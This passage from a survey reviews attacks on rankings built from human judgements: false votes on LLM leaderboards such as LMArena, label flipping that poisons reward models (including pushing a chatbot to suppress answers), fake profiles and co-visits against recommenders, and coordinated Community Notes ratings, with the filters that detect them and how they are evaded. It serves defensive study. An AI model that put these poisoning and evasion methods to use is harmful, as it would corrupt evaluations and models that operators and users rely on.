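Huang, Shen and colleagues found that rankings based on confidence intervals were also sensitive to deleting a small share of the votes. On some leaderboards, the leader then no longer held first place alone. LMArena publishes intervals, but Hays and colleagues note that in March 2026 it did not allow models to share a rank. Readers who look only at the ranks therefore see a definite order even where the votes do not support one.

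### Earlier attacks on rank aggregation

Researchers had attacked rank aggregation, which combines many comparisons into one ranking, before they turned to language model leaderboards. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* studied how an attacker could put a chosen candidate in first place under two common methods, HodgeRank and RankCentrality. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences fit the comparison results with the least squared error. RankCentrality uses a random walk that usually moves from losers to winners, and scores each candidate by the share of time the walk spends there.

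The attacker starts with scores that put the chosen candidate first and calculates how many comparisons of each kind would produce them. The paper proves that this attack succeeds against both methods if the attacker has complete information, and it develops versions for attackers who know less.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, objected that such attacks are unrealistic because the attacker has to change the data after everyone has voted but before the operator calculates the ranking. Nobody can change the result of a finished match. In their version, the attacker can only add false comparisons while the real ones are still coming in, without knowing what will come next.

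In this version, the operator keeps only a random sample of the incoming comparisons. The analysis covers two standard sampling methods. One keeps each comparison with a fixed probability, and the other maintains a fixed-size sample in which new comparisons replace old ones at random. Under both methods, the sample can reflect the mixture of true and false comparisons, so random sampling alone doesn't filter out the attack. The attacker weighs the cost of more false comparisons against how far the ranking still is from the desired one, and stops when the outcome is certain enough.

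Someone voting on LMArena is in a similar position, since they can also only add votes and don't know how others will vote. The main difference is that the attacker in Ma and colleagues' model can invent a comparison between any two candidates, whereas an LMArena voter has to wait for a useful pair. Their results therefore support the idea that adding votes can be enough to manipulate a ranking, but we can't tell from them how many battles it would take.

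### From stored votes to live leaderboards

These researchers worked with stored votes or simulated new ones, and none tried to change a live ranking. Their main results don't account for the platform's safeguards, such as bot detection and limits on voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the platform's operators on such defences, which a later section covers.

Larger leaderboards also take more false votes to manipulate. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of false votes an attack needed grew roughly in proportion. In their data, up to 2,000 false votes could lift many models by two or three places. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same rise there might take around 100,000 false votes.

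This is a large extrapolation, and the experiment supports it less than it seems to. Fleisig and colleagues made datasets larger than the original by resampling the stored votes, which keeps the win rates about the same. If every count doubles, the attacker needs twice as many false votes for the same effect, so proportional growth is almost guaranteed. A real leaderboard also adds models as it grows. The live site has about 300 models instead of 55, which probably means smaller gaps between neighbours and fewer votes needed to cross each one. But any given target then appears in only 0.7% of battles, so a direct voter has to go through more of them.

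Attacks are more practical on LMArena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as the stored dataset. They probably also take less effort against a newly released model, even on a large leaderboard, because its score depends on few votes at first and the site may show it more often than other models to collect more votes.

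## Why raising and lowering an item differ in difficulty

In the formulas given earlier, demotion is promotion with a minus sign. In experiments that test both, however, their difficulty differs, and which one is harder varies. Much depends on the target's state before the attack, such as how many genuine labels it has and whether it is on anyone's recommendation list.

### Push and nuke attacks on film ratings

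Lam and Riedl ran all their MovieLens attacks in both directions on the same 22 films. A minus sign in the fourth column means that ratings moved the wrong way.

| Recommender | Profile | Fake users | Fall in demotion (stars) | Rise in promotion (stars) | Change in top-40 appearances after demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −39% |
| User-based | Random | 100 | 0.76 | 0.83 | −32% |
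| User-based | Average | 25 | 0.66 | 1.03 | −67% |
| User-based | Average | 100 | 0.96 | 1.30 | −75% |
| Item-based | Random | 25 | −0.05 | 0.03 | +146% |
| Item-based | Random | 100 | −0.09 | 0.07 | +333% |
| Item-based | Average | 25 | 0.33 | 0.36 | −33% |
| Item-based | Average | 100 | 0.36 | 0.47 | −71% |

Promotion moved ratings further than demotion every time. Lam and Riedl suggest promotion may be easier on MovieLens because the average rating, 3.6, is above the middle of the scale. But the target films' average ratings had a mean of 3.06, so their ratings could fall about as far as they could rise.

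A more specific reason may be that the prediction formula corrects for how generously each neighbour rates. An average profile rates the whole catalogue, including many obscure films with low ratings, so its average is probably closer to 3.1 than to 3.6. For a user who averages 3.6, such neighbours give a prediction of 3.6 + (5 − 3.1) = 5.5 in a promotion attack, above the maximum of 5, and 3.6 + (1 − 3.1) = 1.5 in a demotion attack, still above the minimum of 1. Random profiles average about 3.6, so they would give the same user a prediction of about 5 in a promotion attack and about 1 in a demotion attack. This fits the results, in which the two directions differed much less with random profiles.

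The love/hate profile uses the same correction to strengthen demotion. It gives randomly chosen filler items the highest rating and the target the lowest, so the target's rating is almost four stars below the profile's average. The survey *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) classes it as a nuke attack that needs no additional knowledge. Sundar and colleagues call it highly effective for demotion but, with the ratings reversed, less effective for promotion. By the formula, either version could move a typical prediction to the end of the scale, but a film predicted at 3.6 can fall 2.6 stars and rise only 1.4. Like any profile whose other ratings are all 5s, the love/hate profile should fail against a recommender that computes correlations only over shared films.

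A high starting score therefore makes the top of the scale easier to reach but leaves more room for a fall. This difference is hidden when changes are reported as a share of the largest change possible, as *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) does. In its demotion test on MovieLens-1M, the target's predicted rating fell by about 85% of the maximum, and the pattern resembled the one for promotion. For a film predicted at 3.6, however, 85% of the maximum is a drop of 2.2 stars or a rise of 1.2. The attack's effect weakened as the ratio N_t/N_f, apparently the number of true ratings per fake one, rose above 0.05.

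Random profiles meant to demote films in the item-based recommender promoted them instead. When 100 of these profiles gave every target film one star, the average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.24 to 1.04. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, although in small examples they had seen an attack on one user have the opposite effect on others. A likely reason is that false ratings affect this recommender only through the similarities between films, and random filler links the target to random films, some of which a given user rated highly. Random promotion also raised the number, to 0.79.

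A more careful attacker can link the target to widely disliked items by using a reverse bandwagon profile, which gives those items low ratings and the target the lowest. Sundar and colleagues describe this profile as slightly more effective than the ordinary bandwagon profile.

### Entering a list and leaving it

A film has to outscore nearly the whole catalogue to enter a top-40 list, but a film already on the list drops off as soon as it falls behind the one in 41st place. With 100 average profiles, Lam and Riedl's demotion attack lowered only about 6% of the user-based predictions to one star, yet it removed 75% of the targets' top-40 appearances.

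Users' top 40 lists contained few target films before the attacks, with an average of 0.57 per user. The demotion attack lowered this average to 0.14, and the promotion attack raised it to 11.5. Demotion was more effective relative to what was possible, achieving 75% of the possible loss, compared with 51% of the possible gain for promotion.

The films already on people's lists may also be the hardest to remove. Increasing the number of random profiles from 25 to 100 nearly doubled the fall in predicted ratings, but it didn't remove more films from the lists. The extra profiles probably lowered the predicted ratings of obscure films that were already on few lists, while popular films kept enough genuine neighbours to stay on them. Lam and Riedl did not check this, because they left demotion out of their analysis of popularity in recommendation lists when so few targets were on the lists before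 the attack.

Low starting hit ratios are common in large catalogues. In *IndirectAD* (2025), which promotes a target through a second item, even a popular Amazon book appeared in the top 20 for only 0.54% of users before the attack. Poisoning at a rate of 0.1% raised this to 0.93%, whereas demotion could have lowered it by at most 0.54 percentage points. An obscure book would have almost no hits to lose, so a researcher who picks targets at random can learn little from a demotion test that counts hits.

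A demotion attack can also ignore most users, since only those likely to see the item matter. *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), which uses a trained model to generate fake users, aimed an attack at the user with the highest predicted score for the target item. The item's score fell by more than 2 points on average among the 80 users with the highest predictions, but rose by nearly 6 among the five with the lowest. Such an attack could hide a product from its likely buyers while recommending it to people who would dislike it.

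### Demotion by promoting rivals

Fang and colleagues tested only promotion, reasoning that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it. This is true by definition, but the amount of work can differ greatly. To push an item off a ten-item list, the attacker has to lift one other item past it if it is in tenth place, but eight if it is in third.

The attacker may not need eight times as many fake accounts, because one account can rate several rivals highly. But the rivals have to rise on the lists of the users who would have seen the target. If the service accepts low ratings, the attacker can avoid this problem by rating the target low.

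A leaderboard has one list for everyone, and raising a single rival above the target moves the target down one place. An attacker who wants two neighbouring models to swap places can therefore either lower the higher one or raise the lower one.

### How votes on record resist both attacks

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulates direct voting to measure how many votes each option requires. Its table covers adjacent models near the top and at the bottom of a 129-model ranking.

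| Neighbours | Votes on record (higher, lower) | False votes to lower the higher model | False votes to raise the lower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 14,514 and 20,071 | 557 | 696 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 20,071 and 77,509 | 454 | 903 |
| 3rd and 4th | 77,509 and 19,307 | 3,125 | 1,236 |
| 4th and 5th | 19,307 and 47,703 | 163 | 322 |
| 125th and 126th | 4,995 and 4,304 | 131 | 150 |
| 126th and 127th | 4,304 and 3,334 | 259 | 213 |
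| 127th and 128th | 3,334 and 3,484 | 162 | 211 |
| 128th and 129th | 3,484 and 2,443 | 158 | 126 |

In seven of the eight pairs, moving the model with fewer votes on record took fewer false votes, whether that meant raising or lowering it. The exception is the pair in 125th and 126th place, where the difference was only 19 votes. That is close to the resolution of the simulation, which recalculated the ranking once every 1,000 interactions, or about every 16 votes.

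The false votes needed to raise or lower a model, measured as a share of its record, never differed by more than a factor of two between the two directions. Lowering the fourth-placed model took false votes equal to 0.8% of its record, and raising the fifth-placed one took 0.7%. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the same number of false votes moves a model's score about a quarter as far if it has four times as many comparable battles.

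The width of the gaps between scores matters too. The third-placed model needed 1,668 false votes to rise two places to first, but 3,125 to fall one place to fourth. Both moves took many votes because the model had a long record. Falling took more, probably because the gap below the model was wider than the two gaps above it combined.

The Bradley–Terry arithmetic also implies that a false loss should move the score of a model near the top more than a false win would, because such models win most of their battles and a loss is less expected. Near the bottom, a false win should move the score more. The table doesn't clearly show this pattern. If the effect was present in the simulation, differences in the models' records and in the gaps between models obscured it.

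A model's maker also has reason to prefer promotion because its own model is easier to recognise. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that the maker knows the training data, can keep a log of the model's answers, and could add a hidden watermark. Someone trying to demote a competitor's model has to identify it without these advantages.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested both directions, but their average of about 74 votes, mentioned earlier, combines the two, so we can't tell from it which was easier.

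### Models just below a dense cluster

The same attack, raising a model's score by 50 points, moves the model up ten places if it has ten rivals in the 50 points above it, but only two places if it has two.

This is why, in regressions by Fleisig and colleagues, the best predictor of how far strategic voting could lift a model was the number of rivals up to 50 Elo points above it. That predictor had a coefficient of 0.35. The next largest was 0.08, for the variation in the model's win rate against different opponents. The number of nearby rivals was also the best predictor for strategic nomination, though only slightly ahead of the gap to the next model up, and the third best for strategic prompting.

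The regressions accounted for 52% to 66% of the variation in how far the models rose. Fleisig and colleagues calculated these figures on the same 55 models they had used to fit 11 coefficients, so the regressions would probably predict less accurately on another leaderboard. But the main result follows almost directly from arithmetic and should hold wherever scores are close together.

The same arithmetic implies that a model just above a dense cluster should be the easiest to lower. Fleisig and colleagues did not test this, because they only tried to raise the target in their attacks. They did examine both directions when they checked how much a ranking depends on which models are in it. Including a whole family of models could move an unrelated model up or down by one to four places. The Claude family had the strongest downward effect on 12 models and the strongest upward effect on 10.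 Removing the same number of votes at random produced some, but not all, of these shifts.

### Equal distances in reward models

Wu and colleagues started promotion at the bottom of the ranking and demotion at the top, so both attacks had to move an item equally far. Demotion worked as well as promotion on chatbot answers, where flipping 0.3% of labels gave 100% success in both directions, and on product reviews with the neural scorer. Results on the Atari games were broadly similar in both directions.

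Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion on the simulated robots, and much easier on Hopper. Flipping 1% of Hopper's labels, or 12 comparisons, gave demotion a success rate of nearly 100%, while promotion reached only about 90% with ten times as many flips. The demotion result came from the simple distance method, which did better than the gradient method with so few flips.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the Hopper result. The movements came from random actions, which rarely produce a good hop, so the best recording may have been unlike most of the others. Few comparisons would then have constrained its score. More generally, the two attacks had different targets, so a difference in success may come from the items rather than the direction. A cleaner test would try to move the same item up and down from the middle of the ranking.

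In one test, demotion succeeded less often than promotion when the operator defended the review scorer by training it with ALIBI, a method that randomises labels. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, promotion still succeeded about 60% of the time and demotion about 40%.

Wu and colleagues tested only promotion in the language model trained on the poisoned scores. Demotion might be easier at that stage, because reinforcement learning acts on answers the model samples, and an answer worth suppressing is usually one the model produces often. But an attacker who wants a chatbot to withhold vaccine information has to suppress every way of phrasing it, while promoting a message requires only one phrasing to succeed.

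### Does a general rule survive?

Neither promotion nor demotion was consistently easier in these results. Promotion moved film ratings further, demotion worked better on Hopper, and the two did not differ on chatbot answers. The most consistent finding is that an item with few genuine labels is easier to move in either direction, though the evidence for this comes mainly from leaderboards and from promotion attacks on recommenders.

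If this result holds more widely, promotion will usually be easier in practice, because a seller typically wants to promote a new product, which has few labels, and demote an established competitor, which has many. The main exception is a competitor near the bottom of a recommendation list, since even a small drop in its score can remove it from the list.

Most papers test only promotion, often on obscure items. Those tests may show an operator how easily false labels can raise a new item's score, but not how many it would take to lower a bestseller's.

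## Evidence from systems in use

Almost all the results so far come from stored datasets. Evidence from working services is limited to one deliberate test on live websites, a few campaigns that outsiders observed, and some simulations of scoring software that companies use.

### False visits on five live websites

A 2017 study by Yang and colleagues tested attacks on live "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. Websites build these lists from co-visits, which occur when someone views two items in the same session. The similarity of items i and j is their number of co-visits, w(i, j), divided by a function f of their total visits, w(i) and w(j). In YouTube's published design, f was the product of the two totals, and in Amazon's it was the square root of that product. Each item's page lists the items most similar to it, usually 20 on YouTube at the time, five on eBay and four on Amazon.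 Dividing by total visits keeps popular items from filling every list but favours obscure ones, so YouTube left out videos with too few views.

To promote a target, the attacker picks anchor items, on whose pages the target should appear, and repeatedly visits the target and an anchor together. With YouTube's formula, the anchor's own popularity cancels out. After m fake co-visits, target t overtakes the last item k on the list of anchor a if

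(w(a, t) + m) / (w(t) + m) > w(a, k) / w(k).

Each side is the share of an item's visits that were co-visits with the anchor. Suppose the share for k is 5%. To exceed that, a target with 1,000 visits, none of them shared with the anchor, needs 53 fake co-visits, while one with 100,000 visits needs 5,264. A new item has a share of 100% after its first fake co-visit, so only the minimum-views requirement keeps it off the list.

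The attacker chooses the anchors that will show the target to the most visitors within the budget. The published calculation treats each anchor separately, although fake visits to one anchor and the target raise the target's total visits and so reduce the share it has in common with the other anchors. To demote a target, the attacker promotes the items ranked just below it until the target drops off the list.

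Yang and colleagues tested promotion and demotion attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They spent about a week estimating what they couldn't observe, then attacked for three weeks from a single server. On each site they picked 40 target items at random, half for promotion and half for demotion. They made 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay, and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp.

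On YouTube, the average promoted video got onto the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. Promotion and demotion both worked for more than half of the chosen anchors. Demotion took more fake co-visits because several videos had to rise to push one off a list. In a separate test with 25 accounts created for it, fake co-visits also got a chosen video into the accounts' personal recommendations.

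The other sites were harder to attack. A smaller share of attempts worked on eBay, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its hidden view counts. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others, but some entries on the lists never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. A promoted LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. Once a product sold more than a few copies, Amazon replaced the list with one based on purchases, so the researchers excluded these products from their results.

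The 600,000 views are weaker evidence of the attack's reach than they seem. They average about 3,000 per anchor and all predate the attack, and the study didn't measure how many people later saw or clicked on the promoted videos. It also had no control group, which matters more for demotion than for promotion because a video can easily drop off a list by itself, while a randomly chosen video is unlikely to join 200 chosen lists by chance.

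The promotion results are therefore good evidence that these sites counted false visits and acted on them, but they don't show that the same attack would work today. Google had already described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube when the study appeared, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would affect it.

### Fans who rearrange playlists

Genuine users can also coordinate to promote something they like. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulates fans who add an artist's song to their own playlists at carefully chosen positions. The simulation used a recommender released by the streaming service Deezer and a public set of Spotify playlists.

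In one strategy, fans place their song directly after a song that is rare in the training data. Because the data contains few examples of what follows the rare song, a small number of playlists can determine what the recommender suggests next. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could, in the best cases, get their song recommended more than 20 times as often as equally common songs. The recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed.

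Whether these labels are false is debatable. The fans do like the song, and users have no obligation to arrange their playlists to help a recommender. To stop the fans, a streaming service would have to distinguish coordinated choices about a song's position in a playlist from ordinary ones.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

The clearest evidence of manipulation for money comes from online shopping. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) observed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products involved. Typically, the reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller.

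Average ratings and the number of reviews rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers. After the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that sellers mostly used the reviews to promote poor products rather than to help good ones get started.

The effect on sales is harder to measure, because every bought review comes with a purchase, which raises the product's sales rank even if nobody reads the review. The researchers therefore used a short period in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and concluded that the manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. Ratings can influence shoppers directly as well as through Amazon's ranking, so it is unclear from this result how much of the effect came through the ranking.

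### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of X propose notes correcting misleading posts and rate notes proposed by others. X publishes both the scoring software and the ratings, so researchers can study the system in more detail than almost any other service. The target of an attack is a note, which the attacker may want displayed or hidden.

The core of the scorer is a matrix factorisation. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts user u's rating of note n as

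μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n).

Here μ is a general average, i(u) is the user's generosity, and f(u) and f(n) place the user and the note on a single scale that usually corresponds to political leaning. The note's score, i(n), is what remains after accounting for these. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the support and the score stays low. X displays notes that score at least 0.40 and meet some other conditions.

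Training also penalises large scores. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that count as zero. A note with k ratings therefore reaches the threshold only if

Σ e ≥ 0.40 · (k + 8.97),

where e is the difference between a rating and what the rater's generosity and viewpoint predict. Typical values of μ and i(u) are both 0.17. Leaving viewpoint aside, a "helpful" rating then contributes 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating −0.34. Every new rating also raises the right-hand side by 0.40, so a helpful rating brings the note 0.26 closer to display and an unhelpful one sets it back by 0.74.

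By this arithmetic, a note with only helpful ratings passes the threshold at its 14th rating. One "not helpful" rating then drops it below the threshold, and three more helpful ratings bring it back.

### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Laprevotte simulated both directions on 10,000 notes each, using a reconstruction of the core scorer and coordinated accounts with an established rating history.

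| Coordinated accounts | Displayed notes suppressed | Pending notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Demotion was far easier than promotion at every group size, partly because the two ratings have unequal weight and partly because displayed notes tend to score only just above the threshold of 0.40. Their median score in the reconstruction was 0.416, while pending notes can score far below the threshold. The exact percentages are uncertain because the reconstruction passed only about 60% of the notes that X's own core scorer had published.

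*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers could promote a note on X's Community Notes, where four of the seven authors work. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so the simulated attacker first gives its accounts rating histories that make them look politically diverse, then has them all support the same note. In a test with 100 simulated accounts, these histories gave the accounts positions between −0.4 and 0.4 on the scorer's scale.

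The researchers then took recent notes from X's data and counted how many extra ratings each would need to reach the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, which is the paper's main figure. This assumes that accounts can take any position between −1 and 1. With positions that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0%. For all notes below the threshold, it was 27.2%, of the same order as Laprevotte's 18.3% for ten accounts.

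They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. With the users' values held fixed, fitting a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The note's score is the line's height at position zero. Suppose everyone who liked the note is near −0.5. An unhelpful rating from someone at −1 tilts the line, lowering its left end and raising its height at zero.

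Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30, almost all of it for a month of phone service for ten accounts. This looks too low, because accounts must be at least six months old to rate notes and the estimate doesn't include the ratings that build up their histories. At the paper's own price of five cents a rating, 100 ratings for each of the ten accounts would add $50. The total would still be small for a political campaign.

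Suppressing a whole category of notes takes many more people. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's software on ratings from 10,750 simulated users, some of whom marked down every helpful note with a particular political leaning. The effect became visible when these users made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, no helpful note with that leaning was displayed, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political leaning, as few as 5% of users acting this way could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

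Five per cent of the simulated users is about 540 people, while X's data contain over a million raters. These results are compatible with Laprevotte's, in which a handful of accounts attack one note at a time. But both simulations, like the work of Selvam and colleagues, leave out most of X's other safeguards, including its checks for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously often. X has since added another safeguard in response to Selvam and colleagues' work.

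### Campaigns against displayed notes

Journalists have reported two campaigns to remove Community Notes on X. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. They also submitted notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, but thinks this may be the first documented case of an organised political attempt to manipulate Community Notes.

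The second campaign was public. According to *Get Noted* (2025), from the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note on one of the channel's own X posts, which made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been on display but lost that status about a day after the request. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and one other.

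The coordination is well documented in both cases, but its effect is not. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes, 30.2% of which later stopped being displayed. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential users disappeared more often, so a prime minister's election posts would probably lose more notes than average even without coordination. Indicator reports that the 84 posts did lose more notes than usual, but showing that coordination was the cause would require a comparison with posts by equally prominent politicians whom no group was protecting.

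Displaying a note also changes who rates it. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings increased sharply once a note was visible, and that people whose views differed from the note author's became more negative. A wave of hostile ratings after a note appears is therefore to be expected, with or without a campaign. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that activity is also very uneven. This means a few very active users who happen to agree could look much like a coordinated group.

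### What leaderboard operators have said

As of late 2026, no confirmed campaign of false votes on a public model leaderboard appears to have been reported, although simulated vote rigging has worked repeatedly. In January 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* included a note in which Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any adversarial attempt to manipulate its ranking. The researchers had told the platform about its vulnerability to vote manipulation in August 2024.

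The disputes that became public were about which models companies entered. In April 2025 the platform, by then called LMArena, criticised Meta for not making clear that its entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Neither dispute involved false labels. A developer might not bother with false votes, since choosing the best of many entries can also improve a model's rank and carries less risk.

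### Why there is so little public evidence

Most operators don't publish the records outsiders would need to study these attacks. X releases its Community Notes ratings after 48 hours, which probably explains why so much of the research concerns X. Meta runs a similar system, and its moderation policies are reviewed by the Oversight Board. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* reports that Meta gave it only high-level figures, in confidence. Meta planned to release individual ratings, but they weren't yet available. The board still advised Meta to keep the system out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks, based partly on research into other platforms.

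A successful attack may also leave no evidence. The Telegram requests came to light because the organisers had to reach thousands of people, and the British group came to light because it repeated itself word for word. Ten accounts with varied histories and no public messages would be much harder to notice. Chatbot Arena's statement is open to the same doubt, since a false vote for a good model looks like an honest one.

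It's also possible that attacks are rare or that they fail, though how likely this is depends on the system. Sellers earn money directly from better ratings, and the Facebook groups show that many of them pay for reviews. A leaderboard attack might need thousands of votes to move a model up a few places, and a developer caught doing it would lose much of the credibility it was trying to gain.

Failed promotions on Community Notes may be common but go unnoticed. A note that false ratings push onto the site immediately attracts more raters, many of them hostile, whose ratings may remove it within hours. A suppressed note gets much less attention. Among older pending notes held back only by a lack of ratings, Laprevotte found that 69% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first three days. Demotion is therefore easier to achieve and more likely to last, which may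 be why both reported campaigns tried to take notes down.

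## Detecting manipulated labels and limiting their effect

An operator who suspects manipulation can look for false labels and delete them before training, or limit how much any label can change the ranking. Deletion works well against careless attackers, but most of the filters below can be evaded in known ways, and they also delete honest labels. Limiting influence doesn't require deciding which labels are false, but the methods tested so far give only partial protection.

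### Statistics of fake rating profiles

The oldest detectors look for statistical differences between fake and genuine profiles. Sundar and colleagues describe a widely used statistic called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). For a user u who has rated N items, it is

RDMA(u) = (1/N) Σ |r(u, i) − r̄(i)| / n(i),

where r̄(i) is the average rating of item i and n(i) is the number of ratings it has. RDMA is high for people who disagree with everyone else about items that few others have rated, as someone promoting an obscure film does.

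A larger attack weakens the signal used to detect it. The test film mentioned earlier had 31 ratings averaging 1.9 stars. A single fake 5-star rating would add about 0.09 to the sum in the formula. But an attack size of 3% adds 28 such ratings, which raise the film's average to 3.4 and its count to 59, so each fake rating adds only 0.03.

Other statistics are designed to detect particular attacks. A large gap between a user's top ratings and all their other ratings suggests a segment attack, and filler ratings very close to each item's average suggest an average attack.

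Classifiers can combine these statistics, but they need examples of known fake profiles, which real datasets rarely include. Many later detectors therefore look for groups of suspiciously similar profiles. One divides all users into two clusters and treats the smaller one as fake, so, as described, it would flag real users even on a site that nobody had attacked.

Attackers can disguise their profiles with only a small loss of effectiveness. They can add random noise to the ratings, give the target 4 stars instead of 5, choose filler items only from popular ones, or mix several kinds of profile in one attack.

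### Outliers and high losses among comparisons

False comparisons are harder to find than fake profiles because the attacker leaves the items unchanged and reverses only their order. Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of filter developed for other poisoning attacks.

The spectral filter represents each comparison as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and removes the comparisons that lie furthest along it. This can expose a batch of poisoned examples that share an unusual feature. But a flipped comparison is two ordinary items in the wrong order, and 90 of them among 30,000 probably have little influence on the main direction of variation.

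The high-loss filter trains a model on all the data, removes the labels that fit the model worst, and trains again on the rest. Wu and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had flipped. This gave the defender an advantage, since a real operator wouldn't know how many labels had been flipped.

Even so, the filter can make a successful attack stronger. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, 21 flips give the target 51 wins and 49 defeats. The target's estimated chance of winning is then 51%, so each win has a loss of −ln 0.51 = 0.67 and each defeat a loss of −ln 0.49 = 0.71. The filter removes the 32 labels with the highest loss, all of them honest defeats. That leaves 51 wins and 17 defeats, and the target's estimated chance of winning rises to 75%.

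Larger models cause a related problem because they can fit every label, as the neural scorer of product reviews did on clean data. The false labels then have low losses too, so the filter cannot detect them.

Neither filter had a significant effect on the attack against chatbot answers. They made little difference in most cases on the simulated robots, and neither was particularly effective on the product reviews. The high-loss filter helped somewhat on the Atari games. Wu and colleagues also tried a newer filter, Meta-Sift, but left it out of the chatbot test because training the large model repeatedly would have taken too much computation.

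### Testing voters and votes

A leaderboard operator can examine each voter's habits as well as individual votes. An attacker who votes only for the target still has to choose an option in every other battle, and always abstaining or always declaring a tie leaves an obvious pattern. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice many times in a row and discards their next 200 votes. Even when the rule required 100 identical choices in a row, it removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained.

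Long runs are common in this attack because the target appears in under 2% of battles. In any stretch of 100 battles, the attacker has about a 21% chance of not encountering the target. But an attacker who picks a random winner when the target is absent avoids the rule.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test that can catch random voting. The operator uses past votes to estimate how likely a normal user would be to cast each of an account's votes, and computes

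T = −2 Σ ln P(vote).

A vote for a model with an 80% chance of winning adds 0.4 to the account's T, and a vote for its opponent adds 3.2. The operator then simulates many normal voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

In simulations, this test identified attackers who voted at random when the target was absent. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to imitate normal votes, because their false votes for the target were a tiny share of an otherwise ordinary record.

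Min and colleagues found that the test also caught attackers who voted on the target's rivals and chose each vote using the full voting record. When these attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain. Attackers who relied only on the published scores were hard to detect even without this precaution.

The operator can add random noise to the scores it publishes to help detect attackers. An attacker who copies the published ranking in their votes will then vote slightly differently from honest users, so the operator can check whether an account's votes fit the published scores better than the original scores. More noise makes attackers easier to catch, but it also puts more models in the wrong place on the leaderboard.

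An attacker with many accounts can keep the number of suspicious votes on each one low. Min and colleagues therefore also tried judging each vote separately, discarding it if the winner's chance of winning, calculated from historical scores, was too low. The table shows how many places a model starting in 92nd place still gained.

| Filter discards wins with a chance below | Votes only for the target | Votes on rivals too, with the full record | Votes on rivals too, with published scores |
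|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

With the strictest filter, attackers who also voted on rivals still gained six or seven places. Many of the false votes that help attackers are on models of similar strength, where either result is plausible, so the filter can't remove them without also removing most honest votes.

Correcting the scores for answer length didn't stop these attacks either. Arena has a version of its leaderboard with this correction, so that models can't win just by writing longer answers. In simulated attacks on that version, votes on rival models raised four target models by about four places on average. One of them, Vicuna-7B, gained up to 13 places, compared with at most nine on the ordinary leaderboard.

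### Honest people who look like attackers

Filters based on unusual behaviour also catch honest people with unusual preferences. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 30 honestly prefer the less popular one. Under a reward model that predicts this 70/30 split, each of those 30 labels has a loss of 1.2, and each of the other 70 has a loss of 0.36. A high-loss filter set to remove 30 labels deletes every minority label, and a reward model trained on the rest learns to predict unanimous agreement.

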